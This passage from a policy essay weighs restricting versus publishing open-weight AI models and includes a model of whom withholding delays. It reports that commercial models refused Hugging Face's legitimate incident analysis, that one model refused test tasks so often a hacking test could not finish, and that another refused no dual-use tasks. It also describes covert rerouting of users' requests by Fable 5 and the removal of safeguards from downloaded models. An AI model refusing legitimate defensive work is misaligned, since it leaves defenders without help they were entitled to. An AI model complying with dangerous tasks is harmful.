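Chip controls also do little about the quickest route, downloading a model that somebody else has trained. Commey observes that they may slow a Chinese laboratory's next training run but can't stop it from publishing a model it has already trained. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work only at the right chokepoints. American policy has also been unsteady. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a broad rule on chip exports before companies had to comply. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it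 would refuse them.

The argument for restriction is strongest for biology, because a pathogen can spread by itself, vaccines take time, and nobody can recall published weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Voluntary restraint looks unreliable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

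Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that screening DNA orders helps no matter which model an attacker uses. That is a good reason to screen orders, but a government could do so and also support a ban. A ban that stays narrow would address much of their worry about expanding enforcement.

Nonproliferation would need China's agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that bitter rivals have cooperated before to keep dangerous materials from others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, came 23 years after the first nuclear test, when five states already had the bomb. China's position is still unsettled, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

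### The case for publishing weights

That month, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights in response to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic, which he runs, had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Deciding what to do about models that are both useful and dangerous is harder.

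Supporters argue that defenders need models they control, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2. It had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse, and commercial models refused to help because the evidence contained real attack code. Running GLM-5.2 on its own computers also kept the evidence private. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

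The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence for releasing weights to everyone. Commey suggests two alternatives: a vetted model that a hospital or power company runs privately, and an emergency mode in which a closed developer relaxes its safeguards for identified responders.

Another argument for open models is that they could prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks this is the clearest reason for them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* gives an example of what a dominant supplier can do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it passed requests that looked like attempts at distillation to an older model without telling the user. It apologised and made the practice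 visible after researchers objected. Relying on a few models also carries a security risk, because a flaw in one would affect every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Windows in the 2000s.

Harmless open models could provide much of this competition, but developers can't easily separate general skill from dangerous skill. A rule against publishing dangerous models could therefore cover most of the best ones.

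Open weights also protect users from losing access. When the US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days, anyone running a downloaded model was unaffected. AISI lists this dependability among the benefits of open models, along with privacy and some kinds of safety research. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that open models let activists resist authoritarian governments.

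For now, users of the best open models depend on Chinese developers for new versions. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. This would make users less dependent on China, but having more publishers of strong open models would also tend to shorten the open–closed lag. Users can also often remove safeguards from models they download.

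The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can get it easily.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models that question as a choice by a laboratory that already has a dangerous AI system. The laboratory can keep the system closed, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers can steal or copy the system, or build a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some can get the capability only if the laboratory shares or publishes it.

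The model assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced plan and that each group either has an adequate substitute or has none. Waiting times for a substitute are again independent and exponentially distributed, and λ is one divided by the average wait. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, immediate release adds this much to the group's expected capability at time *t*, compared with withholding:

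*q*e^(−λ*t*)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. Release therefore makes the most difference to groups that would otherwise wait longest for one.

If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a capability gives those attackers more time with it than defenders have. This doesn't mean the laboratory should publish, because publication also helps opportunistic attackers and can't be undone.

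The table shows two cases at the one-year mark. The waiting times are adapted from Commey's examples. The capability is worth 1 to sophisticated attackers and 1 to defenders, and a unit of it does as much harm when attackers use it as it prevents when defenders use it. The values for the harm from opportunistic attacks and from irreversibility are invented.

| | Withholding helps | Withholding hurts |
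|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers' average wait | 5 years | 6 months |
| Defenders' average wait | 8 months | 2 years |
| Benefit of release to defenders | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Harm from sophisticated attackers | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cost of irreversibility | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Net effect of release | −0.90 | +0.17 |

The first case could describe a terrorist group with few technical contacts facing large software companies, and the second a foreign intelligence service facing small hospitals. In the second case, withholding the model keeps it from the hospitals, while the intelligence service probably gets an equivalent anyway. But withholding would be better in that case too if the harm from opportunistic attackers were above 0.37 instead of 0.20.

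Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 7.7% of combinations when the range was narrower and 32.3% when it was wider. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do.

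The assumption that waits are independent matters most when applying the model to AI in 2026. The most likely substitute for a closed model is a competitor's open one, which reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. If a competitor publishes after five months in the second case, 57% of sophisticated attackers but only 19% of defenders will already have found a substitute. Everyone can then download the open model, so the laboratory's decision to withhold its own matters for only five months, whether it helps or hurts. Hospitals would still need longer to start using the open model.

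### Measures for weeks, months and years

Most of these writers accept some delay, provided that defenders use it. What they can do depends on how long it lasts.

| Time available | What defenders can finish | What restriction can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Patch software that updates automatically, disconnect exposed systems, warn operators | Private testing, early notice to software makers, closing abusive accounts |
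| Months | Search and repair major open-source projects, test security at hospitals and utilities, rehearse recovery | Early access for defenders, identity checks, independent testing before release |
| Years | Replace equipment that nobody can update, add backup power, develop broad vaccines | Chip tracking, an international ban on publishing a narrow class of weights |

If the lag is only weeks, nearly all its benefit comes from a few software makers that can update millions of machines at once. They need to hear about the capability before the public does.

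When a lag lasts only months, it matters who gets early access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels policy institute, considers a lag of about six months useful to defenders, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Commey would tie early access to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that can't install them alone, so that it doesn't become mere privilege. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check flaws found with AI and pass them to the defenders responsible. It had begun to receive and rank reports, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were fixed. Lawfare recommends that the US government also hire more technical staff and standardise its testing of open models. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models did not cover open ones.

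Defensive projects that take years have to start before the capability exists, or at least before it spreads. Bernardi and colleagues note that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. In biology, the buffer period before capabilities spread may already be running out. Toner judged in 2025 that this period had begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. By mid-2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which was only months behind the best closed models on SaferAI's biology tasks.
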